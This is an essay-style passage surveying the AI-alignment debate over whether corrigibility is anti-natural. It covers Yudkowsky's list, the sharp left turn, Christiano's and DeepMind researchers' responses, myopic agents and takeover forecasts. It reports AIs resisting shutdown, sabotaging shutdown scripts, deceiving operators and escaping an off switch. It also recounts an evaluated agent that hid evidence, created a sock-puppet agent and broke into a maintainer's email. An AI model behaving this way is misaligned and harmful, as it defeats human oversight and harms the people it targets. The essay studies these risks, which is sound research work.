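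The next day, Soares gave a reason that did not depend on anything special about corrigibility. He argued that almost every training problem rewards patterns of thought that are useful across many domains, and that these patterns have a simple mathematical form. He said that the problems don't teach human values in the same way, and that no simple boundary separates what people value from everything else. Shah doubted this. He thought a lot of human values were implicit in the text that language models learn to predict, and that training on human feedback was fairly close to training on values.

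### What corrects a wrong goal?

Item 21 turns Soares's contrast into an argument:

1. Questions of fact have one right answer, or a small group of them. So do questions about how to find things out and about which actions will bring about a given result.
2. When an AI gets these wrong, reality corrects it. Its predictions fail, and training adjusts whatever produced them.
3. Goals have no single right answer in this sense. An AI could hold any of a great many goals, think carefully about them, and keep them.
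4. Training corrects a wrong goal only if the goal leads to bad scores. A goal that earns good scores in every training case survives, even if it would be disastrous elsewhere.
5. When the AI becomes able to act far outside its training, its abilities will therefore still work, but its goal may turn out to be the wrong one.

Suppose developers train the hospital's AI only in settings where treating people is the only way to shorten the waiting list. An AI that wants patients treated and an AI that wants names removed from the list will behave identically and get the same scores. If either believes that a ward has twenty beds when it has ten, its first schedule will fail and it will correct the belief. The developers then put the AI in charge of the booking system, where it can also remove names by making people give up. By then it knows how many beds there are, but nothing has tested which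 of the two goals it has.

In item 22, Yudkowsky added that general intelligence is easy for training to find because a relatively simple structure explains why it works. He saw no similarly simple core of alignment. His evidence was again that humans evolved without coming to pursue genetic fitness, and he thought the timing of this divergence was also a warning. In item 15, he pointed out that farming did not break the link between human behaviour and fitness. Contraception and much else came later, in a burst very fast compared with natural selection, and many of the conditions that had kept behaviour in line with fitness failed together.

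The contrast between beliefs and goals is most convincing when training scores only results. Developers may also grade an AI's conduct, but items 18 and 20 repeat Yudkowsky's earlier point to Shah that such ratings can be faulty or manipulated. This makes human judgment a much less reliable check on goals than failed predictions are on beliefs, though how much less depends on how well people can supervise the AI.

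The argument applies equally to any goal developers choose, not just corrigibility. Items 21 and 22 don't imply that a truly corrigible AI would stop being corrigible.

### The sharp left turn

Soares published a longer version of the argument the same month, in *A central AI alignment problem*. He used the term "sharp left turn" for the moment when an AI starts to work well in domains far beyond its training. He wrote that good capabilities form an "attractor well". Many kinds of training push an AI towards the same ways of thinking, much as balls dropped anywhere in a bowl roll to the same spot. The well does not determine what the AI uses this thinking for, so he called that a "free parameter". He saw no comparable well that would pull an AI towards the goals its makers want.

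He illustrated this with a fictional company, OpenMind, whose researchers train an AI in video games to pursue objectives they describe in English. They teach it to let certain characters, marked as operators, remove it from a game. They also stop it from strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft and find that it answers moral questions well, so they conclude that alignment is easy. They have also trained it not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely. That training still holds after the sharp left turn, because clear thinking helps with any goal, but the training to accept shutdown stops working, and the AI starts to deceive its operators when this is useful.

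Here Soares went beyond items 21 and 22. He argued that becoming more capable actively breaks the earlier training, because an AI that understands its situation has a reason to survive, and this reason works against the training. He compared this to how mistakes in arithmetic disappear once someone learns arithmetic properly. This is the anti-naturality claim again, so the essay combines two separate predictions. An AI might end up with a goal nobody chose and still let people switch it off, or it might have exactly the goal its makers intended and refuse to be switched off.

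Soares thought the turn could happen without an AI improving its own design, since humans overtook the other animals without improving theirs. He called the problem a normal one of mastering a scientific field, not an extraordinarily difficult one, and said he was pessimistic mainly because almost nobody was working on it. In a follow-up essay, he reviewed current research proposals to explain why he thought the field was neglecting the problem.

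He also asked whether the prediction was unfalsifiable. He expected AIs to score better and better on tests of alignment before the turn, so good scores would not reassure him. A better technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, and so might seeing AIs pass certain levels of capability without the turn, though he could not specify those levels in advance. He admitted that sceptics would probably remain sceptical until it was too late, and called this inconvenient. His answer leaves anyone who does not already share his model with very little to check.

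One reader of Soares's essay wrote that AI training resembles evolution in some ways and differs in others. The reader argued that any solution to alignment will rely on a difference, so the example of humans can't by itself show which proposals will fail. The reader also questioned whether scientific ability and the coherent pursuit of goals must arrive together, even if they have the same underlying structure. The reader's analogy was that matter and energy are fundamentally the same thing, but someone who predicted before the industrial revolution that people would soon produce huge amounts of both would have been wrong about matter. Another commenter noted that evolution selects behaviour directly, whereas some AI designs learn a world model and a reward function separately and then plan. The commenter expected this to help alignment carry over, but not nearly enough to solve the problem.

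### Ev comes back after 100,000 years

Byrnes also finds evolution a poor comparison for AI training, and in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* he replaces it with a story. A minor goddess called Ev designs humans and wants them to have as many descendants as possible. She gives them sensible drives, such as a liking for sweet food, tests them in the Africa of 100,000 years ago, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games, contraceptive pills, and people who take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. The humans brought this about themselves, because they kept making discoveries, and each one gave them choices her tests hadn't covered. Byrnes expects the same of an AI that can build on its own discoveries without limit.

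He contrasts this with the view, which he takes from Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope, that alignment carries over *further* than capabilities. People usually find it easier to know what they want than how to get it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a super-plague can still firmly oppose making one. An AI that learned such preferences could apply them to inventions that no human understands, and could ask whenever it was unsure.

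In Byrnes's view, this assumes that the AI is already motivated to respect those preferences and stays motivated each time its understanding of the world changes. He thinks a lot depends on supervision. Ev was away for 100,000 years, while developers can check on an AI far more often and tell it what they think of each new option. Byrnes still ended up mostly pessimistic, because he doubted that people would keep up. His version of the argument is more useful than the list's because it identifies something developers can partly control, which is how far an AI gets on its own before someone checks on it.

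### Two approaches and a false sum

Yudkowsky stated the anti-naturality claim itself in item 23, which is only three sentences long. The first says that corrigibility is anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning and repeats the line about coffee. The second cites MIRI's failed off-switch designs. The third adds that many lines of reasoning against corrigibility may appear only at high levels of intelligence. This makes the claim harder to test, because a weak AI that accepts shutdown may not have thought of the reasons to refuse.

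In item 24, he divided alignment into two approaches. One is to build what he called a Sovereign, an AI that wants exactly what people would want on reflection, so nobody would need to be able to stop it. The other is to build a corrigible AI, which doesn't want exactly what people want but lets them correct it anyway. He thought human values were too complicated for anyone to teach on a first try, which rules out the Sovereign. Corrigibility looked less hopeless to him, but still "lethally unworkable", because it runs against behaviour that is useful for almost any goal.

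Yudkowsky warned that people hide the difficulty from themselves by switching between the two approaches. Suppose a critic objects that the hospital's AI will have slightly wrong values, and its makers answer that they will correct it. When the critic objects that the AI will resist correction, the makers answer that it will want what they want. Each answer relies on the approach that the other objection challenges. Yudkowsky's dispute with Shah over CIRL had followed a similar pattern until Shah separated the two purposes of corrigibility.

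The second commenter on Soares's essay accepted this division but preferred the other approach, in which an AI learns its user's preferences directly. The commenter considered corrigibility unnatural and poorly defined, but recognized that MIRI thought learning preferences directly would be harder. Someone can therefore agree that corrigibility is anti-natural and conclude that developers should rely on it less.

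Yudkowsky explained the obstacle to corrigibility with a new version of the arithmetic comparison he had used with Ngo. Developers want a system that has learned the general method of addition to make an exception and hold that 222 + 222 = 555. He stressed that the system wouldn't start out neutral about this sum. Training might produce the false answer, but he thought this exception was "incredibly likely to break" on new problems far from the training examples.

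The developers have made an exception for 222 + 222, but the system will also meet 221 + 223, 2 × 222, and the question of how many apples two people have if each has 222. Its general method gives 444 for all of these, and the system will give that answer unless the developers add an exception for each new problem. Similarly, they might train the hospital's AI to leave its off switch alone, and then find that it has copied itself to another computer that has no off switch.

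This comparison also explains what items 21 and 22 leave out. General intelligence is compatible with any goal, just as arithmetic is compatible with any choice of which sums to do. But Yudkowsky thinks accepting correction conflicts with general intelligence, in the way that a wrong answer conflicts with arithmetic.

But 222 + 222 = 555 is false, and anyone who accepts it along with the rest of arithmetic can prove that 111 equals zero. Accepting a shutdown doesn't contradict any fact, and an agent can coherently prefer it. Some apparent exceptions in arithmetic also follow a rule. On a clock face, nine plus five is two, and a child who understands clocks can apply the rule to any pair of hours without getting worse at ordinary addition. The comparison with arithmetic is a strong warning against using a collection of separate examples to train an AI to accept correction. It would not apply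 to a form of corrigibility with a general rule, and whether such a rule exists is a separate question.

### What the shorter version left out

The list leaves out the laser analogy, the time machine and the fruit trades. Someone who read only item 23 would learn that staying switched on is useful and that MIRI had failed to design around this, but not why Yudkowsky thought the conflict was inherent in good planning. The arithmetic comparison partly explains why.

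Item 23 also leaves out some of Yudkowsky's earlier hedges. He had told Ngo that corrigibility was "moderately strongly contrary" to a powerful generator of plans. In Shah and Yudkowsky, he said he *suspected* that it was anti-natural, though he also stated this flatly the same evening. He also noted there that some forms of corrigibility might be less anti-natural than others. Item 23 has neither qualifier and treats corrigibility as a single thing. Omitting the distinction between forms matters most, because low impact or a willingness to drop a plan halfway might be achievable even if a perfect off switch is not.

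Yudkowsky kept the most important qualification, but put it in the preamble. There he wrote that nothing on the list was impossible in principle, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He also set a low bar for success, which was a powerful AI with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. In November 2021, when Ngo remarked that Yudkowsky kept describing things as possible but really hard, Yudkowsky had added, "to do correctly on your first try when a failed attempt kills you." With the preamble included, he was making the same kind of claim in the list as in the dialogues, only more confidently. But people often read a numbered point alone, and item 23 then sounds like a law about minds.

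### The claim in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in the online resources for their 2025 book. *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"* opens with an old joke about a man who is glad he dislikes spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and he can't bear the stuff. The joke works because the only thing wrong with eating spinach is that he dislikes it. But he would have good reason to refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder, however happy it would make him later. They argue that an AI would normally see a change to its goals the same way, as making the future worse by its present standards.

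They define "anti-natural" there as running counter to the kinds of machinery that underlie powerful general intelligence. They also worry that training may teach an AI only "brittle proxies" for corrigibility, which look right in tests but fail as the AI gets smarter. An AI that has learned to predict human text might even act like a corrigible AI for reasons unrelated to being one.

*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* (2025) reverses the 2022 analogy, in which arithmetic stood for good planning and corrigibility for a false sum. It compares corrigibility to addition itself, and researchers to people who know that 2 + 7 = 9 and 12 + 4 = 16 but have never grasped the general rule. They can't tell which examples to train on, or how to check that the system has learned addition and not something else. This version is easier to defend because it requires only that nobody has found the rule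 yet. Yudkowsky and Soares say the subject is not exhausted. Their workshops included a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but far fewer people have worked on the problem than on string theory. They also think that if a natural design for a correctable AI existed, some simple reflection of it should have turned up in their toy models.

Another text reprinted in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* makes the generalization argument again without relying on evolution. In its example, a colleague, Bob, is tested as a possible dictator by first being made mock dictator of a town. He behaves well, but the townspeople can still beat him up, and he has no army to send against the parliament. Similarly, an AI that can't take over never has to choose whether to do so. People would have to predict what it would do once it could, using an untested theory of how minds change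 as they grow.

### Objections to the restatement

In the most detailed objection in the discussion of *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a commenter complained that when an AI resists control, people who share MIRI's view say they predicted it, and when someone finds an ordinary explanation, they say current models are too stupid to count. One example was the 2024 experiment with Claude 3 Opus. The original researchers had suggested that such behaviour emerges as models get larger, but a later study found that inability was not the reason most other models didn't show it. In another case, Palisade Research reported that models working on maths problems sabotaged a script about to shut them down. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, found that the models seemed confused about what their operators wanted. They stopped resisting when the instructions made clear that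 allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task.

A member of Palisade replied that this was too simple. In Palisade's tests, models sometimes resisted even after many explicit instructions about priorities, and they resisted more when Palisade moved the instructions to the developer's part of the prompt. Another participant argued that a model that recognizes a test will act for the benefit of the testers, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do in a real case. But if that is right, tests in which a model resists are weak evidence too, including the one that Yudkowsky and Soares cite.

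Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, thought the toy models assumed too much. They give an agent fixed preferences that are separate from its beliefs, and they leave out the resources that thinking uses. He added that evolution had a very long time to produce such agents and mostly didn't. A defender compared this to throwing out Newton's theory of gravity because it has gaps. Others answered that physicists know when Newton's theory applies, but nobody knows when expected utility does. Another critic said that strong confidence would require something like twenty papers, each weakening the assumptions in a different way and showing which impossibility results survive.

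The same critic expected corrigibility to get worse as AIs become more intelligent, but slowly enough to manage for some time. Suppose that every time the length of the tasks an AI can do doubles, the training it needs to stay corrigible also doubles, while its total training grows by half. After ten doublings, corrigibility would take up (2 ÷ 1.5)¹⁰, or about 18 times, its current share of the total. The critic thought companies could manage this because they currently spend so little on corrigibility, but gave at least a 15 percent chance that it would get much worse by the time AI could make the economy ten times larger. The growth rates are guesses, but the calculation shows that developers could keep AIs corrigible even under a real and growing pressure against it, at least while that pressure grows smoothly, which it would not do in a sharp left turn.

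Harms accepts that the pressure exists, but he wrote in the same discussion that he did not see why Yudkowsky and Soares were so sure it would win. He thought there might also be an opposing pressure, in which a roughly corrigible AI helps its makers make it more corrigible, and he did not know which would be stronger in practice.

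## How did Christiano, DeepMind's researchers and others answer the list?

Christiano posted his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), on 19 June. It lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, and he warned that he was mostly stating the disagreements without arguing for them. Only two of the disagreements mention corrigibility. He directly answered one sentence of item 23, the one citing MIRI's failed off-switch designs. Otherwise he disputed related premises, such as how suddenly AI will improve and how much people can learn from weaker systems.

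### The failed search as evidence

Christiano wrote in disagreement 11 that MIRI's failure to find a "coherent formula for corrigibility" was "not much evidence" that corrigibility is unworkable. He argued that society had put very little total effort into alignment. He also thought MIRI would probably make no significant progress on most of the problems that established research fields solve routinely, so MIRI could fail to solve a problem that wasn't unusually hard. He thought nobody yet knew how hard alignment was, and that people might well fail even if it was easy.

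Christiano added in disagreement 13 that Yudkowsky tends to give up on a whole line of research because one technique doesn't immediately work, even though the research's success depends on details that future researchers will get to choose. He thought Yudkowsky was suitably open-minded about how a future AI might cause trouble, but much less so about how future people might prevent it. This is a fair complaint about item 23, since the 2015 theorems rule out only particular designs. It is less convincing against the pattern in how those designs failed, because several agents that scored worlds differently depending on whether the switch was pressed misused it in similar ways.

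MIRI's researchers may have learned more from their attempts than they managed to write down. According to *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, an early draft of the online resources for Yudkowsky and Soares's book attributed their confidence to technical intuitions they had gained from this work. Christiano had already written about such intuitions in 2022, arguing that a mathematician may have a reliable feeling about whether a theorem is true, but that two mathematicians with opposite feelings should settle the matter by proof. He added that if Yudkowsky's intuitions came from experience of the world instead, they should help him make better predictions than other people, and he offered to compete with Yudkowsky on any questions Yudkowsky liked.

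Christiano said much less about the first sentence of item 23, which contains the anti-naturality claim. In disagreement 8, he called Yudkowsky's reasoning about "convergent incentives and the deep nature of consequentialism" too sloppy to reach correct conclusions, but he didn't say which step was wrong or describe a planner that would accept correction. He also didn't refute the laser analogy from 2021.

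### What Christiano accepted

Some of Christiano's points of agreement are close to MIRI's own arguments. He thought AI systems would ultimately be "wildly superhuman", with perhaps only a few years between weak systems and very strong ones. If powerful unaligned systems were running on a server farm, he saw very little chance that humanity would keep meaningful control of its future. He also expected that companies could sell valuable AI products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures would not force them to solve it in time.

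Christiano agreed with much of what Yudkowsky argued in item 21. He thought an AI learns how the world works more reliably than it learns a general habit such as trying to help people. If developers trained the hospital's AI on records of what a kind nurse would do, he expected that it would eventually learn to predict whatever process had produced the records, including the mistakes in them, instead of becoming kind.

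Christiano also accepted that, above some level of ability, AIs with many different motives would score well in training, because a good score lets an AI keep its influence over the world. He thought there was probably no fixed reward that people would be happy to have an arbitrarily smart AI maximize. He was most hopeful about rewards that get smarter along with the AI, for example because people use AI to help them judge its work.

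In 2022 Christiano already thought that training could easily produce an AI with a goal its makers didn't choose, and that such an AI might hide that goal. He doubted that these problems were as hard as Yudkowsky believed, or that people would have to solve them all at once.

### Learning before the decisive attempt

In Disagreement 1, Christiano separated two claims that he thought Yudkowsky often conflated. He accepted that people have to get alignment right the first time they run an AI that could take over, but rejected the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Researchers can build small models of alignment failures and measure how well they understand a network's internal workings. Shah had made a similar distinction in November 2021.

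Deception is the obvious difficulty, because if an AI looks aligned, its makers see no failure to learn from. Christiano answered that people can study this problem in advance too, by deliberately producing deceptive behaviour in weaker systems. He argued that if they solve it, they can go on to study the other problems, whereas failing to solve it would kill them before they saw those problems. Item 13 of the list had already allowed for such experiments, provided that people correctly foresee which problems will appear later.

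Christiano also doubted that an AI would hide its abilities while it waited for a chance to act, because developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, and that training selects against any system that holds back. He therefore expected people to see somewhat less impressive achievements before an AI could design nanotechnology. This is a good reason to expect warning about what AIs can do, but less reason to expect warning about what they want, since, as Christiano had accepted, an AI can do its most impressive work while concealing its goal.

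### Small steps instead of a leap

Items 21 and 22 concern an AI whose abilities suddenly start to work far outside its training. In disagreement 9, Christiano replied that developers can keep training an AI as its intelligence gradually increases, so they don't need to rely on training from when it was weak once it is very intelligent. The makers of the hospital's AI, for instance, would train version 7 to accept correction using situations it understands, then do the same for version 8. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's forecast of a large change in the nature of AI was probably wrong and "clearly overconfident".

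Small steps give the makers a chance to repair what goes wrong at each one, but only if they notice it. Suppose every upgrade has a 1 percent chance of breaking the AI's willingness to accept correction, and nobody would notice if it did. The chance that this willingness survives 50 upgrades is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. If the makers catch and repair nine out of ten breaks, the chance rises to about 95 percent.

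A reader who reassessed the whole list in April 2026 thought Christiano's forecasts had proved more accurate than Yudkowsky's. Developers had only had to handle the difference between one model and the next, and no sudden jump had occurred even though AI was already doing a lot of AI research. Christiano had also predicted in disagreement 15 that early systems would take on large projects by combining abilities learned on smaller tasks that provided quick feedback. The reader considered this a good description of how companies were training AI by then.

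One commenter replied that danger can rise suddenly even if ability doesn't. A model that can't quite deceive its way through its makers' tests is fairly safe, but a slightly better one might pass, be deployed inside the company, and tamper with the training of its successors. Another commenter reported that Christiano had recently put only a 40 percent chance on a slow takeoff, which he defines as the world economy doubling over four years before it first doubles in one. These replies are a good reason not to treat a few years of smooth progress as proof that it will continue, but that progress is still evidence against the most abrupt versions of Yudkowsky's forecast.

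### Breeding for corrigibility

In disagreement 18, Christiano called natural selection, Yudkowsky's main example, a weak analogy for AI training, because developers can shape training deliberately. He preferred the comparison with animal breeding. If people had actively bred humans to be corrigible and friendly, he thought this would probably have worked across the whole present range of human ability. He added that if the smartest of the friendly humans had carefully kept the programme going, it might have broken down only at a level far beyond current human abilities.

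The breeding analogy is the closest Christiano came in the post to a positive argument against anti-naturality. If competence worked strongly against corrigibility, the breeders should run into trouble early, as cleverer generations became harder to control. Christiano expected the breeding to fail eventually, but only after the breeders had got a long way. However, nobody has carried out this experiment, and breeders can select only for what they observe, so a clever person who understood the programme could act friendly in order to have children. Christiano himself drew only a tentative conclusion from the analogy.

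### AI that helps before it is dangerous

Much of Christiano's hope depended on the order in which AI acquires its abilities. In disagreement 7, he predicted that AI would help with alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous. AI would start by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes. He expected that by the time it could double the pace of AI research, it could also greatly speed up alignment research. He agreed with Yudkowsky that this doesn't eliminate the problem, because if people can't solve alignment, it isn't obvious that AIs will.

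People would still have to judge the AI's ideas, and Yudkowsky had argued that they couldn't check a plan powerful enough to save the world. Christiano replied that in almost every field of research and development, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. He also argued that the danger didn't have to be ended by one decisive act. He thought aligned AIs could reduce it in less dramatic ways, such as improving alignment research, demonstrating the risks convincingly, and taking up opportunities for growth that a dangerous AI might otherwise have used.

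Some alignment proposals have AIs check one another. Yudkowsky objected that sufficiently intelligent AIs would cooperate against their makers. Christiano answered that developers don't need to rely on the AIs' incentives, since they can use training to select systems that raise convincing objections to other systems' plans. He also thought an AI was more likely to become superhuman at research than at persuasion, because companies would train it mainly for research and give it tools for that work.

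This means the first useful AIs might need to be corrigible only while they help people design their successors, which could rely on better methods. Ngo had hoped for something similar, and this plan likewise fails if an AI good enough at alignment research is already good enough to deceive the people checking it.

A reviewer writing in December 2023 traced Christiano's disagreements to three sources: how fast AI would take off, whether people could align systems built with ordinary methods, and what kinds of argument deserve attention. Another reader of the post thought most people in the field were closer to Christiano where he and Yudkowsky disagreed. DeepMind's alignment researchers ran a small test of this two months after the list appeared.

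### What DeepMind's researchers thought

Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated all 43 items on a scale from agreement to disagreement, with optional comments. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, published the results on 12 August as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). The eight answered anonymously, and Krakovna sorted the ratings for each item so that nobody could follow one person's answers through the list. They spoke for themselves, not for DeepMind.

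Only two or three people commented on each of the items that matter most here:

| Item | The team's overall view | Reasons in the comments |
|---|---|---|
| 21: abilities carry over further than alignment | Among the most controversial | One agreed. Another mostly agreed, but noted that humans can carry their alignment over to new situations, so an AI might too. |
| 22: alignment has no simple core | Among the most controversial | One mostly agreed, but thought "help this agent" was a fairly simple core. Another was unsure, because some systems might naturally settle into alignment. |
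| 23: corrigibility is anti-natural | Among the most widely accepted | One agreed, but denied that everything tends towards *pure* consequentialism. Another mostly agreed, but thought people could avoid building arbitrarily consequentialist systems. A third mostly agreed but called the item misleading, and cited a comment by Christiano on corrigibility. |
| 24: people confuse two unworkable approaches | Among the most widely rejected | All three accepted that the approaches differ or that confusing them is bad, but doubted that researchers were doing so. Two also rejected the suggestion that neither approach could work. |

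The team's answers to items 23 and 24 are compatible. It largely accepted that corrigibility is anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning, but expected the difficulties of building corrigible AI to be surmountable, especially if developers could avoid making an AI that judges everything by its consequences. Byrnes had reached much the same position in his reply to the Ngo dialogue. The disagreement with Yudkowsky was therefore mostly about how strongly training pushes an AI towards pure consequentialism, which the team listed among its main unresolved questions. The team suggested giving feedback on how an AI works as well as on its results, and limiting what the AI knows about its own situation.

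Several answers elsewhere in the poll resemble Christiano's. Item 10 describes training an AI in safe conditions and hoping that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. One respondent asked why developers wouldn't also train it in the dangerous conditions to behave as they want. That would be difficult in the case Yudkowsky worried about, where a single mistake is fatal, but developers could still do it in only moderately dangerous conditions.

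The poll is weak evidence about the claim. All eight respondents came from one team that worked on building corrigible systems, so they had presumably not given up on the idea. Everyone had read the original list at some point, but some rated short summaries of the items. The summary of item 23 included only its opening claim and omitted MIRI's failed designs and the warning that new reasons against corrigibility may appear only at high intelligence. A respondent could easily have agreed with the summary but rejected the two omitted points.

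Krakovna and her colleagues also noticed that people often accepted an argument as stated but disagreed about how much danger it implied, and then chose something like "mostly agree". They thought separate ratings for truth and danger would have worked better. The comments are also incomplete. Item 21 divided the team, but the only people who commented on it agreed or mostly agreed, so the poll doesn't record why the others didn't.

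About a year later, Krakovna guessed that the team's opinions were probably similar or had moved somewhat towards disagreement, but she had not repeated the poll. She found the best language models "surprisingly non-consequentialist" for how capable they were. The reader who reassessed the list in 2026 noted that AI agents could by then understand the arguments against corrigibility but still followed amended instructions without resisting. A commenter replied that these agents were not very coherent, and expected them to become less corrigible as they became more coherent.

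Shah, who now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, still doubts that a catastrophic mismatch between an AI's goals and humanity's is the default. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he knew of no particularly compelling argument that it was, but that the existing arguments were suggestive enough to make it plausible, which he thought was reason enough to put a lot of effort into preventing it.

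### An AI that cares only about today

One reply to item 23 proposed a kind of agent that MIRI had not tried in its 2015 paper. A *myopic* AI cares only about what happens in the very near future. It may still choose actions by their consequences, but it won't give up anything now for a benefit later. Being switched off tomorrow wouldn't affect anything it values, so it has little reason to resist. It also has no reason to behave well today in order to take over next year.

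Suppose the hospital's AI removes ten names a day. If it leaves its switch alone, there is a 40 percent chance that the staff will shut it down permanently tonight, and otherwise it will keep running. Disabling the switch costs it two removals today but guarantees that it will continue. If each day counts *d* times as much as the day before, the two choices are worth

leave the switch alone: 10 + 0.6 × 10 × *d* ÷ (1 − *d*)

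disable it: 8 + 10 × *d* ÷ (1 − *d*)

| Weight of each day compared with the day before (*d*) | Leave the switch alone | Disable it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 10.7 | 9.1 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 18 |
| 0.9 | 64 | 98 |

The AI leaves its switch alone as long as *d* is below one third, but this limit depends on how much the AI loses by disabling the switch. If the loss falls from 2 removals to 0.2, the limit drops to about 0.05, and an AI with a *d* of 0.1 will disable the switch too. Impatience is therefore not enough to make an AI safe if the AI is good at finding ways to tamper that lose it little. Even an AI that gives the future no weight is only indifferent to its switch, so it would break the switch for a small gain today, like the agent with the correction term in 2015. It would also resist a shutdown that came in the middle of today's work.

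Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI himself, had defended a version of the idea in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), posted on 16 November, just after Yudkowsky's sessions with Shah. He wanted a myopic AI to imitate the answers of an imaginary group of people. In this group, a person answers a question with the help of many copies of themselves, who can consult further copies in turn. The AI's only goal would be to give the group's answer, regardless of what happened afterwards.

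An AI of this kind might still create a less short-sighted helper, or influence people to make its next answer easier. Hubinger thought such problems were not very hard to solve. To demonstrate this, he pointed to a decision rule under which an AI assumes that its actions can't affect what any other agent decides, so it expects to gain nothing from manipulating anyone. He admitted that the rule was less natural than he would like, because its designers have to specify what counts as an agent. Another participant asked whether he was confident that it worked.

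Someone also asked why myopia should be more natural than obeying humans. Hubinger answered that people already know how to build myopic optimizers if the optimizers don't have to compete with other AIs, whereas nobody knows how to build even a weak optimizer that obeys humans. This is a good argument for starting with myopia. But setting aside competition is a large exception, since Yudkowsky's claim was about systems that can do superhuman engineering.

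Yudkowsky joined the discussion under Hubinger's post. One participant summarized his view as saying that a useful pivotal act probably requires planning over a long period, and that a myopic system can't solve a difficult problem of that kind. If the AI imitates a group of people who do plan ahead, the long-term planning moves to that group, and the danger moves with it. The first person to answer the myopia proposal under "AGI Ruin" objected similarly that a myopic AGI would be weaker, so its supporters should say which weaker pivotal act they had in mind. Christiano and DeepMind's researchers would have rejected the premise of this question, because they didn't think safety required a pivotal act in MIRI's sense.

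The same commenter raised a more basic doubt about whether an AI would stay myopic, calling a myopic AI possible but "very unnatural". Even someone who cares only about the next minute needs to understand that a rock will still be there next year. The commenter thought long-term planning would come just as naturally to a capable AI, and that nobody knew how to separate such planning from caring about the result. Of the first thousand programs one might find that think about long-term matters, the commenter expected all to care about them too.

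The proposal's author replied that intelligence and goals are largely independent, so an AI could prefer one paperclip now to a hundred in a minute. Another reader pointed out that plenty of clever people are short-sighted. These replies show that such a mind could exist, which the critic had already granted, but not that training would produce one. The argument has moved from corrigibility to myopia, but the two sides still disagree about what happens by default.

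Developers would also have to confirm that the AI was myopic. An AI with long-term plans has a reason to act myopic during training, and the proposal's author thought that telling it apart from a truly myopic AI would probably require tools for inspecting an AI's internal workings that nobody had yet developed. The author presented myopia as one line of research among several, and said that people shouldn't consider the question of corrigibility closed until they had explored myopia. That conclusion seems right. Myopia is a clear case in which choosing actions by their consequences gives an AI little reason to resist shutdown, but nobody has shown that an AI can stay myopic when it is trained for long and difficult work.

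### Christiano's warning in 2026

Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, shortly after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he opened by saying he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would be in charge and pursuing goals, and people would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person would be to stop the US military.

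In an interview published the following week, Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) asked Christiano how large the risk was over the next year. Christiano said it was closer to 10 than 1 percent, and would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. He gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that he put the chance of a takeover over three years near 50 percent if AI companies took no proactive steps.

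Christiano's explanation starts with how companies train AI. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, describes his concern that this rewards an AI for getting a high score rather than for helping, and that AIs are learning to game the grading. He gave an example from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude had posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge, and the project's maintainer obstructed it. The agent hid evidence of its actions, created a second agent that posed as a user to support its request, and broke into the maintainer's email.

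Christiano's explanation doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's view that corrigibility is anti-natural. The agent does behave much like the planner in Soares's laser analogy, since it treats a person as an obstacle and finds a way past them. But an AI that has learned to want high ratings has a reason to resist its operators simply because it has the wrong goal. The example also doesn't show what would have happened if training had consistently rewarded the agent for giving way to people, so it doesn't test whether good training in accepting correction would wear off as an AI became better at planning.

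This explanation is not new for Christiano. In 2022, he already thought that powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately disempowering humanity, and he listed the dangers of training on rewards among his agreements with Yudkowsky. According to Patel's summary, he still expects better training, through fixing faulty rewards and building better graders, to help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and he hopes that AIs will find a solution while they are rapidly improving. This is a less confident version of what he wrote in disagreement 7.

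He has moved closer to MIRI on how little time there may be. His reply to the list relied on people learning from one generation of AI before they built the next, and they would have far less chance to do that if superintelligence arrived within a year. Even if corrigibility is natural, people could run out of time to work out how to train a corrigible AI. He told Patel that companies should pause research on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft, saying "I think they should stop that right now" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

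## Is there a simple principle of corrigibility that an AI could learn?

Yudkowsky compared training an AI to accept correction with training it to believe a false sum. The comparison fails if corrigibility follows a general rule that an AI can learn, as adding hours on a clock does. Arbital's page on corrigibility describes a candidate rule. The AI should understand that it is flawed, that the processes it would use to find its flaws may be flawed too, and that the programmers are less flawed. It should therefore accept their corrections even when they look like mistakes. Yudkowsky and Christiano both suspected that a principle like this exists, but they disagreed about whether an AI could learn it from examples and would keep it as it became smarter.

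### Christiano's ravine

Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, used the word broadly, for an AI that helps people find out whether they built it correctly, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. He favoured an "act-based" agent, which acts on what its overseer wants in the short term. Such an agent switches off because the overseer wants it to. Unlike the agent in the 2015 off-switch paper, it doesn't need finely balanced scores, and unlike the agent in the off-switch game, it doesn't have to learn anything new from the press of the switch.

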